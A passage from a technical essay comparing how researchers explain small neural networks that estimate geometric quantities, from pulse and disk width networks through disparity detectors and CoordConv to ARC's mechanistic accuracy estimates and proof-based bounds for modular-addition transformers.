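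Dagès and colleagues are more cautious about the networks for both polarities than about the one for bright disks. They suggest that the one-filter map could be measuring a quarter of the circle in one corner or the other, depending on polarity, but write that they "do not entirely believe in this explanation" because the network makes large errors and training on one polarity produces different maps. The second reason is weak, because one would expect the maps to differ. A network for bright disks needs only the side with the drop, while a network for both polarities has to treat the two sides alike.

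### Why more filters do not solve the task

The two-channel design also works for disks if one replaces the V-shaped readout with weights proportional to (c − r)/r inside two opposite cones. Four filters are therefore more than enough to handle both polarities, so a lack of expressiveness can't explain why the four-filter network has an error of 1.77 pixels, which is worse than the 1.4 pixels that one filter could reach on clean images by compromise.

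Training may have failed to find a good solution, or the L2 penalty and the noise may make the two-channel design a poor choice under the loss that training minimises. The networks may also have had too little data. With 5-by-5 filters, the 4-filter network has about 4,200 parameters and the 16-filter network about 16,800, which is more than its 10,000 training images. Such a network could partly fit the noise in individual images, which would keep the test error high even if good solutions were available. The paper doesn't report training errors, which would show whether this happened.

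Comparing designed with random starts, as for two-channel pulse networks, could separate the three on the 4-filter network. In some runs, two of its channels would start from the designed weights and the other two from small random ones, with the same loss and optimiser as before. Other runs would start entirely at random. All runs would use newly generated images at every step, which costs nothing here and rules out a shortage of data. The results would be easy to read:

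- If the random starts now reached an error near 0.65 pixels, the original networks had lacked data.
- If only the designed start reached that level and stayed there, the obstacle would be finding the solution.
- If training moved away from the designed weights and the error rose, the penalty or the noise would be to blame, and one could repeat the run without each of them.

The random starts are also worth repeating with Adam, the optimiser used for pulses. The one-filter pulse network came close to its theoretical limit with Adam, while the disk network trained with plain gradient descent did not. The tasks differ as well as the optimisers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the optimiser matters.

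### How many examples a disk is worth

The amount of training data is a plausible obstacle because networks needed a great deal of it for a similar task. In their companion study, Dagès and colleagues measured how a network's error falls as the number of training examples grows. A known model of the data is "worth" the number of examples at which the network's error matches that of a method engineers built from the model. In the study's disk task, the networks had to find the centre as well as the radius.

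The engineered method, Pointflow, first blurs the image to suppress noise and then calculates a field of arrows. One part of each arrow leads towards the nearest strong edge, and the other leads along it. Points released at random places drift to the disk's edge and travel around it, and a path that closes on itself gives a contour. Dagès and colleagues calculate the radius by dividing the average length of the contours by 2π, and find the centre by fitting the equation of a circle to the points. The fit also gives a radius, but it was no more accurate than the one from the length.

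Pointflow thus uses the whole perimeter, whereas the small network, on the authors' reading, uses a quarter of it. Pointflow also achieves independence from brightness differently. The part of the arrow that leads to the edge depends only on the strength of the brightness change, which is the same for a bright disk and a dark one. The part that leads along the edge reverses between the two, so the points travel round the disk in the opposite direction, but the contour length is the same. A single ReLU channel has no operation that discards the sign of the contrast while keeping the position of the edge.

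The study compared this method with three well-known image networks, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, trained on up to 100,000 images. The networks started either from random weights or from weights already trained to classify photographs. The study adapted the pretrained networks to the disks either by transfer learning, which normally reuses the existing features and trains only a new final layer, or by finetuning, which also adjusts existing weights.

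The extended version, *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples for estimation* (Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein, 2025), adds a third task, in which a network must decide whether an image of random dots contains a line and, if so, locate it. Across the tasks, networks needed tens of thousands of examples to match the engineered methods at estimating a quantity, but only thousands to match them at classification. Pretraining the networks on photographs did not change this conclusion.

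These numbers don't transfer directly to the small disk networks. Off-centre disks are harder, the networks in the study are far larger, and the reference method is more accurate than a compromise between polarities. Still, 10,000 images is at the low end of what the study found necessary, so it is worth testing the number of examples before blaming the optimiser. How well pretrained networks estimate geometric quantities from little data is also an open question for more practical tasks, according to *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025), which examines recovering the shift and rotation between two images and the geometric relation between the two views of a stereo pair.

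On the poster for the first version, Dagès and colleagues recommend combining a model of the data with a trained network, but say they had not studied this. Training a 4-filter disk network starting from designed weights would test this advice on a small scale.

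## Other small networks that estimate geometric quantities

Researchers tried to explain small networks that perform geometric tasks long before the pulse study. They usually had another aim, such as understanding the visual cortex or finding out what convolutions can't do, and this affected how much of each network they explained.

### Curvature from shading

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to determine the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from the gradual changes of light and dark across their images. After training, the receptive fields of the network's units (the patterns of light and dark to which each unit responded) closely resembled those of real neurons in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists commonly took these neurons to be detectors of edges or bars, and nobody had previously associated them with shading.

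A short calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how an edge filter can measure curvature. Suppose a matte dome has curvature κ and the light comes from the right, at an angle θ from overhead. Near the top of the dome, the brightness at horizontal position x is approximately

cos θ + κ · sin θ · x

so it rises steadily towards the light, and it rises faster on a more curved dome. If it rises by s from one sample to the next, the filter [−¼, −¼, 0, ¼, ¼] gives 1.5s everywhere near the top. The same filter marks the edges of a pulse, but here there are no edges and its output is proportional to the curvature. The sign is ambiguous, since a hollow lit from the left produces the same brightness slope as a dome lit from the right. One such unit therefore can't tell domes from hollows unless the direction of the light is known.

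Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that it is difficult to deduce what a neuron does from its receptive field alone. Its connections to neurons in later stages, which they call its projective field, also matter. Two units with the same edge filter could have different roles if one fed an output for the amount of curvature and the other an output for its direction. The designed pulse network is an extreme case, because its 32 neurons share one filter and differ only in their positions and outgoing weights.

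The evidence for this conclusion is simple and strong, because the researchers set the task themselves and so knew that the units helped to measure curvature, whatever they looked like. But the conclusion is about how to study a unit, and it doesn't explain why any particular weight has its value. Even a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together may not reveal its role, because units can work by cancelling one another, as the two channels do in the design for bright and dark pulses.

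### Depth from two images

Most points in a scene appear at slightly different horizontal positions in the two eyes. This offset, called binocular disparity, depends on depth. Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, trained a small convolutional network to classify the disparity in a pair of images as near or far, rather than estimate a distance. They also trained versions that chose among 7 or 11 disparities.

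The input was a pair of 30-by-30-pixel patches made from photographs with known depth. The network had 28 filters, each with a 19-by-19 part for the left image and another for the right. It added the results from the two parts and a bias, applied ReLU, and kept the largest value in each group of four neighbouring positions. Two outputs, one for near and one for far, then took weighted sums of these values. The network had 21,254 parameters and was trained on 26,600 pairs, little more than one example per parameter, compared with more than 250 for the pulse network. It classified 99.23% of new patches correctly.

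Only 3 of the 28 trained filters had the same pattern in both parts, shifted by the disparity to be detected. Such a filter detects matching features, which is the obvious way to find a disparity. In *Visual Perception*, a commentary on the study, Read and Cumming (2017) sorted the filters by their response to different disparities. Seven responded most to one particular disparity. Nineteen did not respond at one disparity and responded roughly equally to all others. The other two had a peak and a trough of similar size.

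Read and Cumming explain why a filter's lack of response is so informative. A filter that looks for a match responds more strongly when the contrast is higher, so a faint feature at the right disparity may produce a weaker response than a strong feature at the wrong one. A filter with opposite patterns in its two parts subtracts one image from the other. When a feature's disparity matches the filter's, the two images cancel at any contrast, so the filter doesn't respond.

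In a toy example with single-pixel filters, let L be the brightness of a pixel in the left image, relative to the background, and R the brightness of the pixel a distance d away in the right image. One unit computes ReLU(L + R). Two others compute ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L), which sum to |L − R|. The score for disparity d is the first unit's response minus this sum.

| | Adding unit | Subtracting pair | Score for disparity d |
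|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 0.4, disparity d | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Contrast 0.8, disparity d | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Contrast 0.8, another disparity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Contrast 0.4, disparity d, bright in one eye and dark in the other | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The adding unit gives 0.8 both for a faint match and for a strong feature at the wrong disparity. The subtracting pair distinguishes these cases because it is active only when the images differ, and its activity counts against the match. Goncalves and Welchman call this use of mismatches "proscription". As in the pulse network, the useful signal is a zero that doesn't depend on contrast, but here the zero comes from cancellation before ReLU rather than from ReLU's cut-off. A blank patch would also leave the subtracting pair inactive, but Goncalves and Welchman excluded patches with little variation in brightness, which has a similar effect to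 the minimum contrast in the pulse data.

### A rule for the readout weights

Goncalves and Welchman found that the trained network's readout weights were roughly proportional to the cross-correlation between the left and right parts of each filter, and the signs in the toy example follow the same rule. To compute the cross-correlation at a disparity δ, one shifts the right part by δ, multiplies it entry by entry with the left part, and adds up the products. The sum is positive if the two patterns agree after the shift and negative if they are opposite. Its correlation with the readout weights was 0.90 for the near output and 0.89 for the far output. A filter with opposite patterns at a near disparity therefore has a negative weight for "near".

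They also derived the rule from assumptions about the units. If r is the activity of a unit and W_L and W_R are the two parts of its filter, the logarithm of the likelihood of disparity δ is

log L(δ) = Σᵢ rᵢ · (W_L ⋆ W_R)ᵢ[δ]

apart from scaling and terms that are the same for every disparity. The derivation has two steps. First, a unit's average response to disparity δ is a constant plus an amount proportional to the cross-correlation at δ, because squaring the sum of the two eyes' signals produces a term in which they multiply each other. Second, if each response varies around its average with independent Gaussian noise of equal size, and the units together cover all disparities evenly, then the best evidence for a disparity is each unit's activity multiplied by its average response to that disparity.

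The trained network meets these conditions only approximately. It uses ReLU instead of squaring, and its overlapping filters receive the same pixels, so their responses are very unlikely to be independent. Goncalves and Welchman acknowledge the difference in activation function but expect it not to change the fundamental response properties.

The two correlations are also less independent as evidence than they seem. All the readout weights started at zero. With the standard loss for this type of layer, each training step changes the near and far weights by equal and opposite amounts, so they should stay exact opposites. That leaves only one independent set of 1,008 readout weights. The paper also counts 1,008, although two outputs need 2,016 connections. For each filter, the rule has to predict the difference between its cross-correlations at near and at far disparities.

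A correlation of 0.9 accounts for about 80% of the variance, which is good for such a short formula. But the rule gives only one value for each pair of filter and output, while the network has 36 readout weights per pair, one for each position left after pooling, so the rule doesn't predict how these weights vary with position.

The filters' horizontal profiles can also be described compactly, with five numbers each. Goncalves and Welchman fitted them with Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out on both sides, and these accounted for about 95% of the variance. This fit is limited evidence about the effect of training, because the filters were already Gabor functions at the start. But the two parts of each filter were identical at first, so training must have produced the differences between them, and the explanation depends on those differences.

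### Evidence that the network uses mismatches

Goncalves and Welchman tested the explanation by removing the seven filters, a quarter of the total, whose two parts had the most similar shapes. Accuracy on random-dot patterns, a standard laboratory stimulus, was 99.93% before the removal and 99.97% after it. Removing seven filters at random usually reduced accuracy considerably, with only a 3.8% chance of leaving it as high as 99.97%. The network evidently doesn't need filters that detect matching features.

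This test shows which filters the network can do without, but an experiment with reversed dots is more informative about what the others do. When every bright dot in one eye is dark in the other, the network is correct only 8.83% of the time, far worse than a coin toss, because it systematically chooses the opposite depth. As the last row of the toy example shows, a reversed match produces strong evidence against the true disparity. In the trained network, reversing the dots left the units that count in favour of the true disparity about as active as before, but made the units that count against it much more active.

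When the dots are reversed, the preference of real neurons in the visual cortex also inverts and becomes weaker, and the network reproduced both effects. Read and Cumming attribute this to each kind of unit having its own threshold. Researchers had built earlier models by hand to produce the same effect, whereas this network learned only from natural images.

Another experiment compared patterns that mix bright and dark dots with patterns that contain only one kind. The network judged depth better with mixed dots, as people do. Mixed dots make it more likely that a bright dot will be matched with a dark one at a wrong disparity, which adds evidence against that disparity. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised average brightness and when they replaced ReLU with squaring.

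The network is less convincing as a model of the brain. Read and Cumming note that only about 16% of real neurons fall silent at one disparity, compared with 68% of the network's filters. They suggest this may be because the visual cortex has to represent many other properties of an image. The figure was 37% in a model that other researchers had fitted to natural image pairs without training it to extract disparity. The network's high share may therefore result from its single task.

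Goncalves and Welchman also built a model with nine filters and set its readout weights by the formula. Its responses to normal and reversed dots resembled those of neurons. It is a designed network in much the same sense as the one for pulses, but they used it to reproduce the trained network's behaviour and did not derive its filters from the task. Their choice of 28 filters for the trained network was arbitrary, and smaller versions also reached high accuracy. They preferred the larger network because it gave them more filters to relate to readout weights, and because a network with only eight or so would have become unstable when they removed some. Dagès and colleagues instead used a small network, which let them derive the weights but left them a single filter to study.

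### The coordinates of a pixel

The pulse network stores position in its readout map, which has a separate weight for each place. *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) studied how well convolutional networks handle position. In one task, the network received two coordinates and had to light up the corresponding pixel on a 64 by 64 canvas. In another, it received an image with one white pixel and had to give that pixel's coordinates. In a third, it had to draw a small square at given coordinates.

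They used 3,136 positions and divided them into training and test sets in two ways. In the uniform split, the test set was a random 20% of positions, so every test position had training positions nearby. In the quadrant split, the test set was one whole quarter of the canvas.

Their remedy, CoordConv, adds two channels to the input of a convolution. One contains each position's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical coordinate, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. The filters then take both brightness and position as input. If training sets the weights on these channels to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution.

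| Task and split | Ordinary convolution | CoordConv |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates to pixel, uniform | 86% correct at best, about 200,000 parameters | 100% correct, 7,553 parameters |
| Coordinates to pixel, quadrant | almost 0% correct | 100% correct, 7,553 parameters |
| Pixel to coordinates, uniform | error below half a pixel, 85,000 parameters | near-perfect, 900 parameters |
| Pixel to coordinates, quadrant | error of about 5 pixels, 12,000 parameters | near-perfect, 900 parameters |
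| Drawing a square, uniform | overlap of 0.83 at best, 183,000 or more parameters | overlap of 1, 9,490 parameters |

Training an ordinary network to 86% took over an hour, while CoordConv took 10 to 20 seconds. Larger networks, with up to 1.6 million parameters, did no better, and the largest memorised the training positions. In the second task, no ordinary network worked on both splits. The one with 85,000 parameters failed completely on the quadrant split, and the one with 12,000 did poorly on the uniform split.

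Liu and colleagues blame the fact that a convolution treats all positions alike, but they did not separately measure the contribution of the other parts of their networks to the second task. The readout is a likely cause of the difference between the splits. The 85,000-parameter network ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each region of the image. In principle, such a layer can output the coordinate directly if each pixel's weight equals its coordinate. But training can set the right weight for a region only if the white pixel sometimes appears there. In the uniform split, the convolutions and pooling spread the effect of each pixel over its neighbours, so nearby training examples can set the weights for a test position. In the quadrant split, no training example is close enough to set the weights for positions throughout the test quadrant.

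The pulse network should have the same weakness. If it were trained only on radii below 0.25, it would not learn the outer part of the readout line and would fail on wider pulses, even though the line is straight.

The 12,000-parameter network has a different problem. It ends in global pooling, which combines the values from all positions into one and so discards where they came from. Only indirect traces of position remain, such as the effects of the image border and of layers that skip positions. With coordinate channels, the pooled values already include position.

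### A solution by hand

Piekniewski (2018), in *Autopsy of a deep learning paper*, a scathing blog post, objected that the result was trivial. To prove the point, he wrote down a network that turns a pixel into coordinates without any training. If A is 1 at the white pixel and 0 elsewhere, x is the horizontal coordinate and W is the width of the image, the network calculates

ReLU(W · A − x)

at every position. Wherever the pixel is dark, the result is zero. At the white pixel it is W − x. Adding up all positions and subtracting the sum from W leaves x. For example, in an image 100 pixels wide with a white pixel at 30, the only nonzero value is 70, and 100 − 70 = 30. A second channel does the same for the vertical coordinate.

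ReLU acts as a switch here, letting the coordinate through only at the white pixel. But the switch depends on the pixel's brightness. At half brightness, the same pixel gives 50 − 30 = 20 and the network returns 80. The task is easy partly because it lacks the varying brightness that makes the pulse task hard.

Piekniewski left the opposite direction, from coordinates to a pixel, as an exercise. It also has a short solution. If u and v are the given coordinates, copied to every position, the network calculates

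ReLU(1 − |x − u| − |y − v|)

which is 1 at the right pixel and 0 at all others. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |x − u| = ReLU(x − u) + ReLU(u − x). The whole network has four channels in its first layer, one in its second, and 25 parameters, 300 times fewer than the network that Liu and colleagues trained.

These constructions support Piekniewski's claim that the task is trivial once the coordinates are available. The experiments are still useful, because training may not find a solution even when one exists. Ordinary networks with over a million parameters failed to light up pixels right next to those in their training set, which was not obvious beforehand. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem while investigating why more complicated networks kept failing, by simplifying the task until only the coordinates were left.

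They explain why one architecture succeeds where another fails by comparing trained networks with and without the coordinate channels. They do not explain how the roughly 900 weights of the successful network produce the coordinates. Those weights may implement something like Piekniewski's switch, but he did not compare his weights with trained ones. Making that comparison would be a natural next use of the pulse study's method.

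### Distances, angles and areas

Recent work covers more geometric tasks but does not explain the networks in more detail. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained sequence-predicting models on tasks about the positions of points, such as computing distances, angles, perimeters and the areas of triangles, and deciding whether a point lies inside a shape. Each task led to a different arrangement of the points inside the model. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, while training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface. Training on two tasks together made the arrangements more regular.

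For most tasks, a weighted sum of a model's internal values was enough to recover the x and y coordinates, so the model contains the positions in an accessible form. The study doesn't explain how the model computes a distance from two positions, what individual weights do, or why some tasks, such as angles, give cleaner coordinates than others.

More complete explanations exist for tasks that are not geometric. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) examined a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that represents each input symbol by only two numbers, so every stage of its computation can be drawn on a flat plot. For an artificial task called plus-last-even, the study reports a nearly complete account of two parts of the network, the representation of the symbols and the attention mechanism that combines them. The account is based on a single trained network,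 and the study recommends training others from different random starts to separate what the task requires from what can vary between networks. The pulse network can likewise use either the left or the right edge.

### How much of each network is explained

The geometric networks differ in what their explanations cover and in the evidence behind them.

| | What the explanation covers | What it leaves open | Main evidence |
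|---|---|---|---|
| Lehky and Sejnowski, curvature | Why edge-like units can serve a task without edges | The values of the weights | Units with a known task that resemble edge detectors |
| Goncalves and Welchman, depth | Kinds of filter, and a rule for the readout weights | The exact shape of each filter, and how its readout weights vary with position | Correlation of 0.9, removal of units, unfamiliar images |
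| Liu and colleagues, coordinates | Why the architecture succeeds or fails | How the trained weights work | Accuracy with and without coordinate channels |
| Dagès and colleagues, pulse | The form of the filter and the readout map, and the range of the bias | The oscillations in the readout map | Derivation, and comparison with trained weights by eye |

Only the pulse study tries to explain individual weights. According to its abstract, the analysis accounts for "every single value taken by the weights". This is true of the designed network but too strong for the trained one, given the oscillations. Still, the study comes much closer to explaining every weight than the others do. Its derivation predicts a weight for every position, up to a common scale, whereas the rule for the depth network predicts only a typical readout weight for each filter.

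This is largely because a pulse is simple enough that its path through the whole network can be derived mathematically. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so Goncalves and Welchman had to take the trained filters as given and explain how the readout uses them.

On the other hand, their explanation has passed tests on images unlike any in the training set. It accounts for the network's wrong answers on reversed dots and for its advantage with mixed ones. Dagès and colleagues tested their networks only on centred pulses and disks, although equally definite predictions for other signals, such as off-centre pulses, follow from their design.

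## How to tell whether a small network is fully understood

The evidence for the explanations described so far can make them credible, but it doesn't show when an explanation is complete. Stricter tests exist.

The simplest test compares the trained weights with weights that a person designed. For the pulse network, this comparison was by eye, so it doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the form that the two sets of weights share. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar objection to Gromov's formula for the weights of a modular-addition network. Gromov showed that each neuron's trained weights consist mostly of one frequency, as the formula requires. The paper argues that much more evidence is needed to establish that the trained network uses this algorithm and not another.

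Another test is to build a network from the explanation and measure how well it performs. Success proves that the explanation describes a working method, but the trained network may use a different one. For example, a design with a first-derivative filter and one with a third-derivative filter both work on clean pulses. Putting values from the explanation into the trained network, as proposed earlier for the readout map, is a more informative test.

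The remaining tests use the explanation either to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy or to estimate that accuracy without running the network on examples. If the explanation leaves out something important, the bound will be weak or the estimate wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without examples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, has done the most to develop the idea of using estimates to test understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, meaning an estimate deduced from the weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

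ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function that returned 1 on all hundred inputs checked. A rough argument from the function's structure puts its average at 0, but sampling would put it at 1. A mechanistic method would count the output as 1 on those hundred inputs and as 0 on all the others, because nothing in the function's structure indicates that the checked inputs are typical.

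ARC judges such estimates by two measures. The more practical one compares their squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network is right with probability p, sampling N inputs gives a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For an accuracy of 95.3% and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, given suitable advice about the network's structure.

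An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so *AlgZoo* suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimate's squared error over many altered networks. An explanation could also simply contain the answer, so *Competing with sampling* requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side. The total is the surprise of the facts that one had to check and found to be true for the explanation, plus the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy once one knows the explanation.

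ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) demonstrates the method on an eight-input circuit of logic gates. The circuit has two similar halves joined by a final gate, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What one has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
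| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate makes each of the 256 results less surprising. The last observation completes the explanation because it means the two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE.

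ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. A table of memorised answers can also pass this test if the network has memorised them and no explanation with fewer bits exists.

### The second-largest of two numbers

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and carry a few hidden values from step to step. The smallest has two hidden values, 10 weights and no biases. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

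ARC first rescales the network so that its input weights are +1 and −1, which changes none of its answers. With letters for the other weights, the hidden values after the first number are

h₁ = ReLU(x₀) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₀)

and after the second number they are

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − p·h₁ + q·h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + r·h₁ − s·h₂)

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The network scores each position and chooses the one with the higher score. The second position's score minus the first's is D = B·g₂ − A·g₁, where A and B are positive. D should therefore be positive when x₁ is the smaller number and negative when x₀ is.

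Each ReLU is either active or at zero, so D is a different linear function in different parts of the plane. These parts are six wedges that meet at the origin.

| Region | Active values | D |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ < p·x₀ | g₂ | B(r·x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ > 0, p·x₀ < x₁ < r·x₀ | both | (Ap + Br)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ > r·x₀ | g₁ | A(p·x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ < q·x₀ | g₂ | B(s·x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0, q·x₀ < x₁ < s·x₀ | both | (Aq + Bs)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
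| x₀ < 0, x₁ > s·x₀ | g₁ | A(q·x₀ − x₁) |

In the four wedges with one active value, D always has the right sign. In the first row, for example, x₁ is below p·x₀ and therefore also below r·x₀, so D is positive. Mistakes can occur only in the two wedges where both values are active, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. There D changes sign where

x₁/x₀ = (Ap + Br)/(A + B) or (Aq + Bs)/(A + B)

A perfect network would have a ratio of exactly 1 in both wedges. In the trained network, the ratios differ from 1 by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

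The error rate follows from this difference. A line with slope 1 + ε makes an angle of about ε/2 with a line of slope 1, measured in radians. The network errs in a sliver of this size on each side of the origin, so the two slivers add up to an angle of ε. Since x₀ and x₁ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is

ε/2π = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

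which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need about 1.3 million pairs to measure such a small rate to within 10%.

ARC counts the bits as follows:

- 10 for the signs of the 10 weights
- 4 for whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1
- 4 for which of the two numbers has the larger coefficient in each wedge with one active value
- 22 for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each.

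The total is 40. ARC finds it plausible that this matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. ARC is "relatively comfortable" calling the network fully understood.

Four of the bits appear to be redundant. In the first row of the table, the coefficients are Br and B, so comparing them only repeats the check that r is above 1. The same is true of the other three wedges with one active value. Removing these four bits leaves 36. The conclusion still holds, but the count depends on how one arranges the argument. The amount of optimisation is also a plausible guess rather than a measurement.

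The analysis also leads to a network that is always right. Its p, q, r and s are all 1, so its hidden values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and its A and B are positive.

### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The same architecture quickly becomes harder to explain as it grows. Each hidden value passes through a ReLU at every step, and the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

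| Hidden values and sequence length | Parameters | ReLU operations per sequence | Trained accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's designed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 10 | 4 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 and 3 | 32 | 12 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 and 10 | 432 | 160 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden values |

ARC still examined the regions of the 32-parameter network, but used approximate symmetries among its weights to reduce the number of checks. This gave two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different amounts of computation and are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, although that is less clear than for the smallest one.

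Checking regions isn't feasible for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Neurons 2 and 4 form an almost isolated pair. When a new number x arrives, they change approximately as follows:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄) and new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum of n₂ and n₄ is the largest number so far. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, the pair (n₂, n₄) becomes (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.7), then (1.2, 0). The sum is 0.5, then 1.2, and stays at 1.2 when 0.8 arrives.

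Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 contains the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 contain almost the same quantity, but each leaves out one recent number when taking the maximum. If the omitted number was the largest, the maximum becomes the second-largest number; otherwise it stays the same. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions in the designed network with 22 hidden values.

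The analysis stopped there. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons with those of the designed network. It also did not track the approximation errors, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. The designed network is more accurate than the trained one, but that doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

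ARC has therefore posed the open challenge of estimating this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Running the network on one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications, so an estimate that uses 29 million, enough to sample 10,000 sequences, would have to be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

Readers partly explained the network in the comments under ARC's post. One described four neurons by a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the neurons' values, though only about 95% for some subsets. Another reader found that the hidden values follow a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert the spiral's angle into a position. When the same reader set every number except the two largest to zero, the accuracy rose to 100%. The network's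 mistakes must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers, and an estimate of its accuracy would have to capture that interference.

In the discussion, ARC asked whether the second reader's account could be turned into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader worked out which ReLUs are active for each arrangement of the two largest numbers and combined the remaining steps into one linear operation. Nobody in that discussion went on to estimate the accuracy. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2026) still said that the target of matching sampling on such networks can be surprisingly difficult to reach.

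Methods for networks with random weights have had more success. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track averages and covariances, as well as higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. For networks 256 neurons wide, the best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

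A random network has no learned algorithm to discover, so a good mechanistic estimate doesn't require a method that a person would recognise. ARC accepts this and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. A more serious problem for the networks in *AlgZoo* is that training has given them structure that the methods for random weights don't account for. Wu and colleagues list both trained and narrow networks as open problems. ARC has since launched a contest for better estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it too concerns random networks.

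### Proofs of accuracy

A proof can guarantee a network's accuracy rather than estimate it. For a finite task, running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. In research discussed by ARC, Jason Gross and colleagues wrote proofs between these extremes for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better guarantees for the same length. The strength of a proof's guarantee, relative to its length, can therefore measure how well the network is understood.

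Yip and colleagues applied this standard to a transformer that computes the remainder of a + b after division by 59. Earlier studies had checked the inputs to describe what its layer of 512 ReLU neurons computes, but had not explained how.

Each neuron mainly uses one frequency k, a multiple of 2π/59, and has its own phase φᵢ. Its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase. For one frequency and a candidate answer c, the neurons together therefore compute approximately

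Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

apart from a factor that depends on a − b. The phases spread fairly evenly around the circle, so each term acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, with width wᵢ. The sum approximates the area

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

over a full circle. This is largest when c is the correct answer. Several frequencies together make the correct answer stand out from the others.

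The guarantee holds because the curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's error at any point is at most twice the distance from that point to the phase where the neuron evaluates the curve. Adding up these errors gives a limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the network on all 3,481 pairs.

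For the four frequencies of the main network, the bound lies between 0.48 and 0.70 of the integral's average size, including the error from phases that are not exactly doubled. The actual error is only 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures some of what the network does, but the bound is still far above the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute this difference to an incomplete understanding of the integration. They know of no efficient way to calculate how the errors partly cancel where rectangles overlap and leave gaps nearby. The bound also does not limit the number of wrong answers, of which this network gives none.

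The mechanism is common but not universal among networks trained from different random starts. In 100 of 151 such networks, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Across those 100 networks, 82% of the frequencies had small integration errors. For these frequencies, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a bound that ignores the explanation.

Even for the main network the explanation was at first incomplete. The factor that depends on a − b is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so the scores should hardly distinguish the right answer when it is close to zero. Yet a formula without the factor fitted the network's scores better, accounting for 98% of their variance instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues found the cause in a weaker component of each neuron, at twice the main frequency. It contributes

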